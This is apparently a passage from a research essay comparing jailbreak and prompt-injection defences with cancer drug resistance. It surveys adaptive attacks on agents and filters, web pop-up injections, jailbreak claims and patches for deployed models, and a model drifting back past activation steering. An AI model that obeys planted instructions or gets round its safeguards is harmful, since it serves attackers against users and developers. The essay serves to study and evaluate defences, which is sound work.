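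More tries generally help the attacker, but not as much as simple arithmetic predicts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under an adaptive attack on coding agents. The success rate was 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be

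1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The rate after ten attempts is close to this prediction, but the rate after 100 is far below it. One likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others, so repeated attempts soon exhaust the easy ones.

Two other choices limit what Nasr and colleagues' results show. They mostly tested each defence alone, although they say their attacks also got past combinations of filters. They also left out defences that make an agent settle its plan before it reads any untrusted text. With such a defence, planted instructions could not have changed the plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack would have failed automatically. Their result therefore applies to defences that rely on recognising or resisting an attack, not to every design.

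### How large is the gap?

Other groups repeated the comparison in 2026 with different models and smaller budgets. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defence, they took the highest success rate of any static attack and the highest of any adaptive attack. These rates averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points.

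Some of this gap comes from the method. The group ran the static attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, ran the adaptive attacks on only 40. It chose those 40 because the undefended model had failed on them under at least one static attack. Taking the highest rate for each defence also exaggerates the effect of a single strong attack. Averaged over all attacks, the mean rate across the seven defences rises from about 13% under static attacks to 24% under adaptive ones.

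Comparing success rates with and without a defence within the adaptive test avoids the difference in cases between the tests. Averaged over six adaptive attacks, the success rate was 32.1% without a defence and 33.8% with PIGuard, so PIGuard gave no protection on those 40 cases. Against static attacks, it had cut the rate from 33.3% to 3.3%. MetaSecAlign cut the adaptive rate to 12.5%. The static results did not predict this difference, because the two defences had almost the same static rate.

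He and colleagues traced part of the gap to training examples that covered too few strategies, the same weakness that makes patches generalise poorly. Using an adaptive attacker to generate more examples did not solve the problem by itself. The attacker earned its reward for successful attacks, so it kept producing variations on what already worked, and its examples clustered around two templates. Training the model on them raised the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

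The group then also rewarded the attacker for finding strategies unlike its earlier ones. It trained new defenders on the examples from successive stages and tested them on a kind of attack not included in the training. The attack's success rate fell from 50% to 20% over the stages with the extra reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The final rates are close, so the result supports using varied attacks but doesn't show a large advantage.

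An attacker may need very little information to adapt. In Ma, Li and colleagues' *AutoDojo* (2026), the attacker learned only how often each attempt had succeeded and had six rounds to improve. On GPT-4o mini, it raised its success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. These rates are lower than many in the 2025 study, as one would expect with such a small budget. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

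Ma and colleagues also show why a low success rate for a static attack may be no evidence that a defence works. The static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to the model would have appeared to work. A fair test has to include the undefended model, just as a drug trial needs a control group.

The attack's success also depended on the user's request. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard on GPT-4o mini in 17.3% of cases when the user spelled out exactly what the agent should do, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to follow whatever a document said. In the second case, planted text can look like part of the task, which leaves a filter little to detect.

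### Agents that browse the web

An adaptive attack may have a high success rate for reasons other than its adaptation. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested defences for agents that use websites. Their attacks were ordinary-looking pop-ups that led the agent to do something harmful, such as download a malicious file or enter login details. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that worked from screenshots alone and against agents that also received a list of the elements on the page.

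But static versions of these pop-ups had already succeeded 92.0% of the time against undefended agents that used only screenshots, and 89.3% of the time against the others. Most defences barely changed those rates. Several had cut the success rate of an older set of pop-up attacks to nearly 0%, but those pop-ups stated their harmful purpose openly. So a new static attack defeated many of the defences without being adapted to them.

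Adapting the attack helped most against defences that had been working. On agents that received the list of page elements, it raised the attack's success rate against a detector called SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard's earlier protection had been partly accidental, because plain borders in the screenshots had triggered many of its alarms. On agents that used only screenshots, adaptation raised the success rate from 60.9% to 88.3% against DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, and from 36.9% to 69.8% against ICD, which gives the agent examples of cautious reasoning.

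Limiting the number of tries may not help much against such attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested pages that had worked on agents running one model, unchanged, on agents running two others. Average success rates ranged from 84% to 95%. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a model of their own, and it would probably work on the real target.

The group also tried to repair one of the detectors by training it on their attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack in the test, but it raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from about 1% for both before retraining. The test appears to have used the fixed attacks, so it doesn't show what would happen if the attacker adapted again.

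### When a defence holds

Some defences have survived an adaptive attack. The clearest examples limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise harmful text. Progent, for example, checks each action against a set of permissions, so it can block an action even if planted text persuades the model to attempt it. In a test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence reached only 2.6%. They stress that they used one weak model and one hand-written attack template, and that stronger automated attacks remain untested.

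*AutoDojo* offers some independent support. Its attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended GPT-4o mini agent and in 7.7% against one with Progent. Two similar defences, CaMeL and ROPE, also largely held, though agents with CaMeL completed substantially fewer ordinary tasks. Checks on a model's output can also work when the forbidden content is easy to specify. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a check for secrets in the output let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed.

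Defences that depend on a model's judgement have also done well in tests by their own developers. He and colleagues used the more varied attacks they had generated to train a model to check whether each action serves the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 10% of cases. The highest rate on Qwen3-4B was 7.5%, or three cases out of 40. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removed planted text even when the attacker knew its algorithm and settings, but the filter's developers designed that attack. Developers know their own defence best, which should help them attack it, but they may overlook the same weakness in testing that they missed when building it.

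An attack can also fail because the attacker was poor. *RAISED* (2026) tried an automated adaptive attack on its own defence, but the attack never received a useful signal about which attempts were better. The paper does not count this as a success for the defence and claims robustness only against static attacks.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used groups of AI agents to attack several models in 100 simulated scenarios, and showed how much the attacker's ability matters. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted the first 150 tries in all 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 within the full 320 tries. A team that tested with only the weaker attackers could have concluded that the defence was complete.

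Argon was still much harder to attack than the other models. With the full budget, the same attacker succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Training can therefore make a model much harder to attack even when it does not stop every attack. The team had switched off Google's separate filters for the Gemini tests.

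The attacks in these scenarios tried to make the model take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to test whether a model follows planted instructions at all, since it might refuse a plainly harmful action for other reasons. The success rates may therefore overstate how often the same attacker could make Argon do something dangerous in a single step. They are more relevant to attacks that cause harm through a series of harmless-looking steps.

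## How far have patches reached in deployed models?

Laboratory tests usually attack a defence that stays the same, but the developer of a deployed model can respond to an attack with a patch. Patches differ in how much they stop. The narrowest stops only the attack that prompted it. A broader patch also stops close variants, such as the same trick disguised differently, and the broadest also stops attacks that work in unrelated ways. In each case, the developer could truthfully announce that it had fixed the jailbreak.

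Cancer drugs also vary in how many forms of resistance they block. In the BEACON trial, binimetinib made many variants of new MEK1 mutations much rarer but had almost no effect on new KRAS mutations, which are a separate route to resistance.

### A patch made from one example

By 2024, defences meant to withstand every jailbreak had a poor record, and attackers had publicly broken one prominent method within hours of its release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and react quickly, and they measured how far such a reaction would reach.

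They put an input filter in front of each of three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, and attacked the models with six jailbreak strategies. To simulate a developer who had just noticed the attacks, they took one successful example of each strategy and had a language model write 1,000 imitations of it, aimed at various forbidden requests. They then retrained the filter on these imitations together with ordinary queries.

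After the retraining, the success rate of the same strategies on new requests fell by a factor of more than 240, an average reduction of 99.6%. The team had also held back a variant of each strategy from the retraining. For example, one strategy put the request into a code, and its variant used a different code. The success rate of the variants fell by a factor of more than 15, an average reduction of 93.6%.

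Testing only the known strategies would have missed a difference between defences. In another method, a language model wrote character patterns for the filter to match. These patterns cut the success of known strategies more than 15-fold, but lost much more of their effect on the variants than the retrained filter did, presumably because a variant can use the same strategy with different characters.

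The filter had already seen an example of every strategy from which the variants came, so they were not an entirely new kind of attack, even though Peng and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution". The team could have checked whether the patch also stopped unrelated attacks by retraining the filter on five strategies and testing it on the sixth. The variants were also static, and the adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* later got past each of the four filters they targeted in most cases.

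The retrained filter refused ordinary queries only slightly more often than before. The team thinks this was partly because the queries used for retraining and testing came from the same collection. A deployed filter would receive a wider range of harmless requests. The method also depends on the developer recognising a successful jailbreak after it happens, which the team assumed in the experiment.

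### An old jailbreak that still worked

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. The testers asked for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct harmful request. Under three kinds of jailbreak, it complied 98–100% of the time in every field and kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

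Someone had already shared one of the three jailbreaks on social media for the model's predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model every time, and using it took about 15 minutes. The other two took about 45 and 150 minutes and required more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window gives.

This is weak evidence about how often attackers get around patches, because DeepSeek may never have made one. Struppek and colleagues write only that any updates to the safeguards had failed to address the known jailbreak. Since the exact published wording is the easiest to train against, it seems more likely that DeepSeek made no patch than that it made one that failed. Similarly, a tumour that grows in a patient who never received a drug has not shown resistance to that drug.

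FAR.AI points out that a developer cannot patch copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. That does not explain this result, though, because the testers used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter or replaced the model with a retrained version.

### The jailbreak claims about Claude Fable 5

The patching of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is better documented. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. That model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including filters it calls classifiers. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

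Two separate jailbreak claims followed within days. One came from a hacker called Pliny the Liberator, who posted screenshots and said that Fable 5 had given useful information about hacking, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that the hacker had got the model to continue despite its refusals, but that the classifiers, which run separately, had kept working.

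Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. In the broad sense, overcoming the model's refusal training can be enough. Anthropic reserves the term for attacks that defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The screenshots could show a jailbreak in the broad sense but not in Anthropic's. Only Anthropic could check which model had produced which output, so outsiders have to weigh a claim by someone known for jailbreaks against a denial by the company that sells the model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, nevertheless states as fact that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

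The other claim, from researchers at Amazon, had larger consequences. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. As Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

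Anthropic maintained that the method had exposed nothing special, since less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic had given her, and said Anthropic was not paying her. She told The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that the report showed "the model working as intended", because the testers had asked for help finding and repairing bugs.

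The exploit fits that description less well than the rest. Anthropic's published list of activities it expects the classifiers to block includes exploit development. Much weaker models can also write this exploit, so it gives an attacker almost nothing new, but under the company's own rules the classifiers should probably have blocked it.

### What the Fable 5 patch achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This figure is Anthropic's own measurement, which the trade press repeated, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US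 Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

That figure covers only the known attack, and Anthropic gives none for variants or unrelated attacks. Because the classifier targets a kind of task rather than a particular wording, it may well stop many variants. That breadth would also help to explain why it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

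Repeated attempts would make a 99% block less effective, though Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, so someone who sends 100 similar requests is more likely to be discovered than someone who sends one.

Anthropic designed the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A user who gets a request in the margin past the classifier has bypassed a safeguard without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic puts all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor category. Because a wider margin blocks more harmless requests, the number of reported bypasses can rise while the system becomes safer.

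A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much more serious. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports that the company, governments and outside groups had not found one in thousands of hours of testing. It adds that someone will probably find one eventually, and that the company aims to make such jailbreaks very expensive and keep all others narrow.

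Later claims suggest that other bypasses of Anthropic's models may have kept working for longer. In July 2026, a researcher working with colleagues at CERT, a security group within the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, described several ways around the protections on Anthropic's chatbots. In December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported the researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked and that the company did not answer emails about it. Both claims rest on the researcher's word. If they are true, this too may be a missing patch, in this case after the developer had been warned.

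### Has breaking a model become more expensive?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has timed how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two unnamed systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, jailbreaking the earlier system took 10 minutes of expert time, and jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

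The experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known vulnerability, but they had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Part of the 40-fold increase may therefore come from the simplest kind of patch, which stops a known attack from working. The new jailbreak still worked about as well as the earlier attack. This is only one comparison between two systems, possibly from different developers, in one of the most heavily defended fields.

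AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, while others took experts many hours to break. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences.

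*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's automated tools. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with these tools would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the weeks around the model's patch, but credits the strongest safeguards to more than a year of investment in layered defences, so the result doesn't measure what that one patch contributed.

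These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. With expert guidance, the testers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can also switch to a model that is easier to jailbreak, because a patch to one company's model doesn't protect another's. Switching only helps if the easier model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

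Expert hours may also become a poor measure of the effort an attack requires as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can take over most of the search, a system that once took an expert seven hours to jailbreak may take mainly computing time, even if its defences are no weaker.

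### Endless search or rising cost?

This record can be read as showing that patching never ends the search for jailbreaks, since testers keep finding new ones, or that patching makes the search harder, since the best-defended systems now take far more effort to break. Both readings can be true. In the earlier example, a model understands a forbidden request in 100 forms and answers it in 40 of them. An attacker who picks a form at random each time needs 2.5 tries on average to find one that works. A narrow patch that closes five of those 40 forms raises the average to 2.9. If a series of patches closes all but one, the average rises to 100 tries, 40 times as many as before the patches, but the attacker still succeeds eventually.

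The practical disagreement is therefore about whether jailbreaks keep getting harder to find as patches accumulate. To find out, testers would need to give equally skilled attackers the same budget before and after each patch and record how long they take to find the next jailbreak of similar severity. If the times stayed level over many patches, each patch would only be replacing one jailbreak with another, whereas longer times would suggest that patching was using up the easy routes. AISI's comparison comes close to this test, but the underlying model changed along with its defences.

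Such a study would also need to keep an unpatched version of the model as a control. Attack tools improve and computing gets cheaper, so the cost of breaking a model could fall even if every patch worked. Attacking the old version with the new tools would show how much of the change came from these improvements. The study would also have to report separate results for the known attack, its variants and unrelated attacks, and the number of harmless requests each patch blocks.

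The severity of a jailbreak is hard to hold constant over time. The draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 rates a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. In one example, a jailbroken model discovers Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way makes sense for a developer deciding which report to handle first, but it could mislead as a measure of progress, since jailbreaks would appear to become milder over the years even if no patch had worked.

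Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, could supply some of the missing data. Anthropic opened one on the platform HackerOne for potential cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 when it redeployed the model. A count of reports would be hard to interpret by itself. Fewer reports could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that fewer people were looking, perhaps because someone else paid more. The count would be much more useful if the company also published how many people took part, how long they spent and how severe their findings were.

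### Which jailbreaks become public?

People seldom publish failed jailbreak attempts, so most public claims about jailbreaks don't show how often attacks fail. A clinical trial counts everyone who enrolled, so BEACON's response rates include the patients whose tumours did not shrink. The structured tests by AISI and FAR.AI are valuable partly because they also record how much effort an attack took, or that no attack succeeded.

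Disclosure rules add a less obvious bias. Struppek and colleagues explain that FAR.AI reports a vulnerability to the developer when the developer can patch it, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. This policy is a sensible way to limit harm, but successful patches may get little public documentation as a result, while failures such as DeepSeek's are written up in detail.

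Criminals have a reason to keep a bypass secret, because it stops earning them money once the developer closes it. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial tool that uses jailbroken Claude models to attack computer systems. That bypass was discovered, but one used by a single careful group might not be.

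Developers can look for such use in their own records. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone circumventing its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. The review provides some evidence that outsiders can't gather, since only the company can see that data. But a harmful request that looks harmless enough to pass the classifiers may also look harmless to whoever reviews it later. Deployed models seem easier to break than they are when failed attacks go unpublished, and harder to break when successful ones go undetected. There is no good estimate of the size of either error.

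## Does anything inside a deployed model look for another route?

Much of a tumour's search for another route is natural selection. Whether a deployed model does anything similar depends partly on whether it meets the conditions for selection, which are stricter than the everyday use of "evolving" suggests.

### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Members of a population differ (variation), some leave more descendants because of those differences (unequal reproduction), and descendants tend to resemble their parents in how well they reproduce (inheritance). Any population that meets these conditions will change over the generations, even if none of its members has a goal.

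Lewontin deliberately kept the conditions general. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and the members do not have to compete for anything scarce. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

He describes an experiment in which selection acted on molecules alone. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and occasional copying errors produced mutants. One mutant withstood a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without it, both doubled every minute. Suppose that one molecule in 1,000 is the mutant when the chemical goes in. After 41 minutes the ordinary RNA has doubled 10 times and the mutant 20.5 times, so the mutant has gained on it by a factor of

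2^(20.5 − 10) ≈ 1,450.

The mutant now makes up about 59% of the RNA. In this example, the chemical only changed which molecules multiplied faster and didn't create the mutant.

Tumour cells meet the same conditions. Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025), in *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, list cells among the units that show heritable variation and differences in reproductive success. In Cabanos and Hata's experiment, the few lung cancer cells that already carried T790M passed it on, and their descendants took over during drug treatment.

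Cancer cells are an imperfect example of natural selection. *Cancer cell lines show high heritability for motility but not generation time* points out that researchers rarely test directly whether cancer cells inherit the traits that matter. Generation time, the time between divisions, is closely tied to reproduction, so the weak inheritance suggested by the title would weaken selection among untreated cells. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the related view that populations of body cells meet the minimum requirements for selection but are not textbook cases. The case for selection is much stronger during drug treatment, because resistant cells can often keep dividing while sensitive cells die.

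### The same test for a model with fixed weights

A deployed model's responses do vary. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled repeatedly and found that the same request can get a refusal one time and a forbidden answer the next.

A deployed model lacks inheritance. Conversations leave its weights unchanged, so the next one starts from the same place whether or not the last one included a jailbreak. An operator runs more copies of the model when more people use the service, but the copies are identical, and one that has just given a forbidden answer is no more likely than any other to be the source of new ones. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general, that many models are single, monolithic entities with no natural source of heritable variation.

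The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds that Darwin's process has to repeat before it can explain an adaptation. It repeats in a tumour, where each round of cell division starts from the survivors of the last, but not in a model whose weights are fixed.

This argument has some exceptions. Some chat services save notes about a user and insert them into later conversations, so text can persist even though the weights don't change. A jailbreak stored that way might keep working for that user, but its success would not produce more copies of it. Developers also decide which versions of a model to keep, and a version that refused less might attract more customers. That would be selection among versions, acting over months through people's choices, rather than a deployed model responding to a patch.

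### Where the adapting happens

Attacks meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Users reword them and combine techniques, people copy them from public lists, and a patch changes which ones are worth copying, much as the chemical changed which RNA multiplied faster. Attacks can also outlive the model they were written for, as the old DeepSeek jailbreak did. The automated search in *The Attacker Moves Second* is close to literal selection, because it keeps the most promising attempts and generates new variants from them.

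Attacks can also improve faster than blind mutation would allow. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models what it calls Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive improvements that their parents acquired by learning. Tumour cells can pass on mutations or changed states, but attackers can also work out why an attempt failed, correct it and publish the result.

However, a successful attack is less likely to spread than a drug-resistant cell. The cell automatically leaves more descendants than other cells, but an attack spreads only if someone shares it, and sharing it alerts the developer. Developers are therefore most likely to patch the most widely copied jailbreaks.

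People search for new jailbreaks, or start the programs that do, so a developer has options that an oncologist lacks. It can close accounts, keep records that help identify a persistent attacker, and report serious cases to the police. It can also pay attackers to report weaknesses instead of exploiting them, which is roughly what a bug bounty does. Threats and payments don't influence tumour cells, and the closest an oncologist can come to excluding them is surgery. Seyedi, Harris and colleagues report in *Resistance Management for Cancer* that removing tumour tissue has extended survival in many cases of metastatic cancer, but surgeons can't always remove every metastasis.

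These options depend on the developer controlling access. A developer can't ban someone who runs a downloaded model at home. Even with a closed model, an attacker can do the trial and error that might get them caught elsewhere and arrive with a finished attack, as the pop-up pages that worked across several models showed. A ban also does little if the user can quickly open another account.

### When a network makes up for a missing part

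A system could find another route without selection. In the AP-1 proposal, a single cell tries out different states of gene activity without dividing. So a model that fails the test for selection could still, in principle, get round a block while computing one answer. Models that pursue a task over many steps are a separate matter, because the task itself may reward getting round the block. The best candidate for rerouting within a single answer is self-repair, which researchers have measured in many networks.

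A language model computes each token in a series of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much one part of the network adds directly to a token's score. They can also remove that part, by replacing its output with zeros or with its output on unrelated text, and measure how far the score falls. If the rest of the network behaved as before, the score would fall by the part's direct contribution. Often it falls by less, and the difference is the self-repair. If a part contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

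McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player played. They removed one attention layer at a time. Attention layers carry information from one place in the text to another. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more, which they named after the monster that grew new heads. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the leading token's score, now lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

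The repair was much less orderly in ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the smaller units that make up an attention layer, from models of several families. Many heads in the later layers showed repair on average, but the repair for a single head could be almost absent on one token and overshoot on another. Up to about 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the running total before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left, regardless of what the model has learned.

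Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier parts. Suppose one part adds 10 to a token's score and a later part, responding to the first, subtracts 7, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the first part leaves the second with nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 3, not 10. The calculation counts the 7-point difference as repair, although nothing in the network has started doing anything new.

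This closely resembles feedback relief, with the cancelling neurons in place of the ERK-dependent brakes. Of the processes inside a language model, self-repair is probably the closest match to the first hours of adaptive resistance.

### Does the network react to the loss?

Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, but came to suspect that the repair might be a by-product of something else. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by turning a signal down in steps instead of deleting it, as earlier studies had done.

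They asked four open models whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The team weakened and then reversed the signal in those neurons and measured what later parts of the network contributed. A backup that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat at first and then rise. What they saw was close to a straight line:

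E = a + γλ,

where E is the later part's contribution to the verdict, λ is the strength of the signal (1 when normal, 0 when absent, −1 when reversed), and a and γ are constants for that part. If γ is negative, the part opposes the signal in normal running, and its opposition shrinks as the signal weakens. Of the 81 parts they could test, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between.

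Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the passive release of a connection that was already there. They studied a single task and chose parts whose effect on words like "true" and "false" was easy to read, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect they checked, far below the earlier 30%, which also suggests that the mix of causes varies with the task.

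Other work supports the idea that the opposition exists before any damage. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined intact models and found that in five of seven families, each layer tends to undo part of what the layer before it wrote. In one model whose training could be followed, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through pre-training and had begun to appear by 21%. Models evidently learn it from predicting text, before anyone trains them to refuse.

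Release may not account for all of the repair. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured its sources using sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. When they removed the ten most important heads from GPT-2 XL, an older model, the repair came to 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. Changes in the rest of the network contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remainder. Some of that 0.51 may also be release, from parts not classed as suppressors, but this can't be determined from the study.

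Their main finding is that, within one family of models, the larger ones repaired themselves less. They compared the models after removing enough heads that each lost 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million weights, restored about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. The small model's suppressing heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits and the large model's about 0.2, so the large model has much less suppression to release. Nobody knows whether the trend continues in today's leading models, which are probably far larger than 12 billion weights, but it gives no reason to expect stronger self-repair in them.

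### Why self-repair is not a push towards forbidden output

Self-repair tends to preserve whatever the network was already computing, which can equally be a refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of attempts to remove refusal from open models, notes that a model with stronger compensation would keep more of its refusals after the same edit, but did not measure this. In a tumour, the returning signal favours growth because selection has favoured cells that grow. Self-repair in a network has no corresponding bias toward the output that its developer wants to block.

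Most patches also leave self-repair nothing to compensate for, because a new filter or a changed instruction leaves every part of the network in place. Retraining does alter the weights, but it scores the model on its final output, after any compensation has taken place. If later layers were undoing the change, the score would reflect that, and training would continue to adjust the weights. Any compensation also lasts for only one computation, so it doesn't build up across users the way resistant cells build up over weeks.

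McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that self-repair exists, because a model in normal use never loses a layer. They conjectured that training might occasionally break parts of a network, which would make spare capacity useful during training. If so, self-repair is left over from training and shows up when researchers remove parts of the model.

A different kind of recovery looks more purposeful. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by adding a pattern for an unrelated subject to their internal activity at every token. Once, when asked how to calculate probabilities, Llama 3.3 70B began to write about body positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to probability, although the pattern was still being added. It recovered this way in 3.8% of answers, while four smaller models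 did so in fewer than 1%. Adding an instruction to get back on track raised the 70B model's rate to 14.8%.

Much of this self-correction seems to be a reaction to the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. After a correction, though, the steered model stayed on topic better than the preceding text could explain, so some of its resistance to steering is still unexplained.

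This is the closest these studies come to showing a model work around an obstacle, and it could matter for safety. The model can't distinguish harmful steering from helpful steering, so if a developer used the same technique to steer it away from a dangerous request, it might drift back to the request. The experiments used irrelevant subjects such as body positions, so they don't show whether this happens with refusals. If it did, the forbidden goal would still have come from the user.

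### Should a developer leave a jailbreak open?

Treatments designed around selection offer another test of the comparison. If the two problems work alike, the strategies behind these treatments should carry over to jailbreaks. One unusual strategy, adaptive therapy, deliberately keeps some of the drug-sensitive cancer cells alive.

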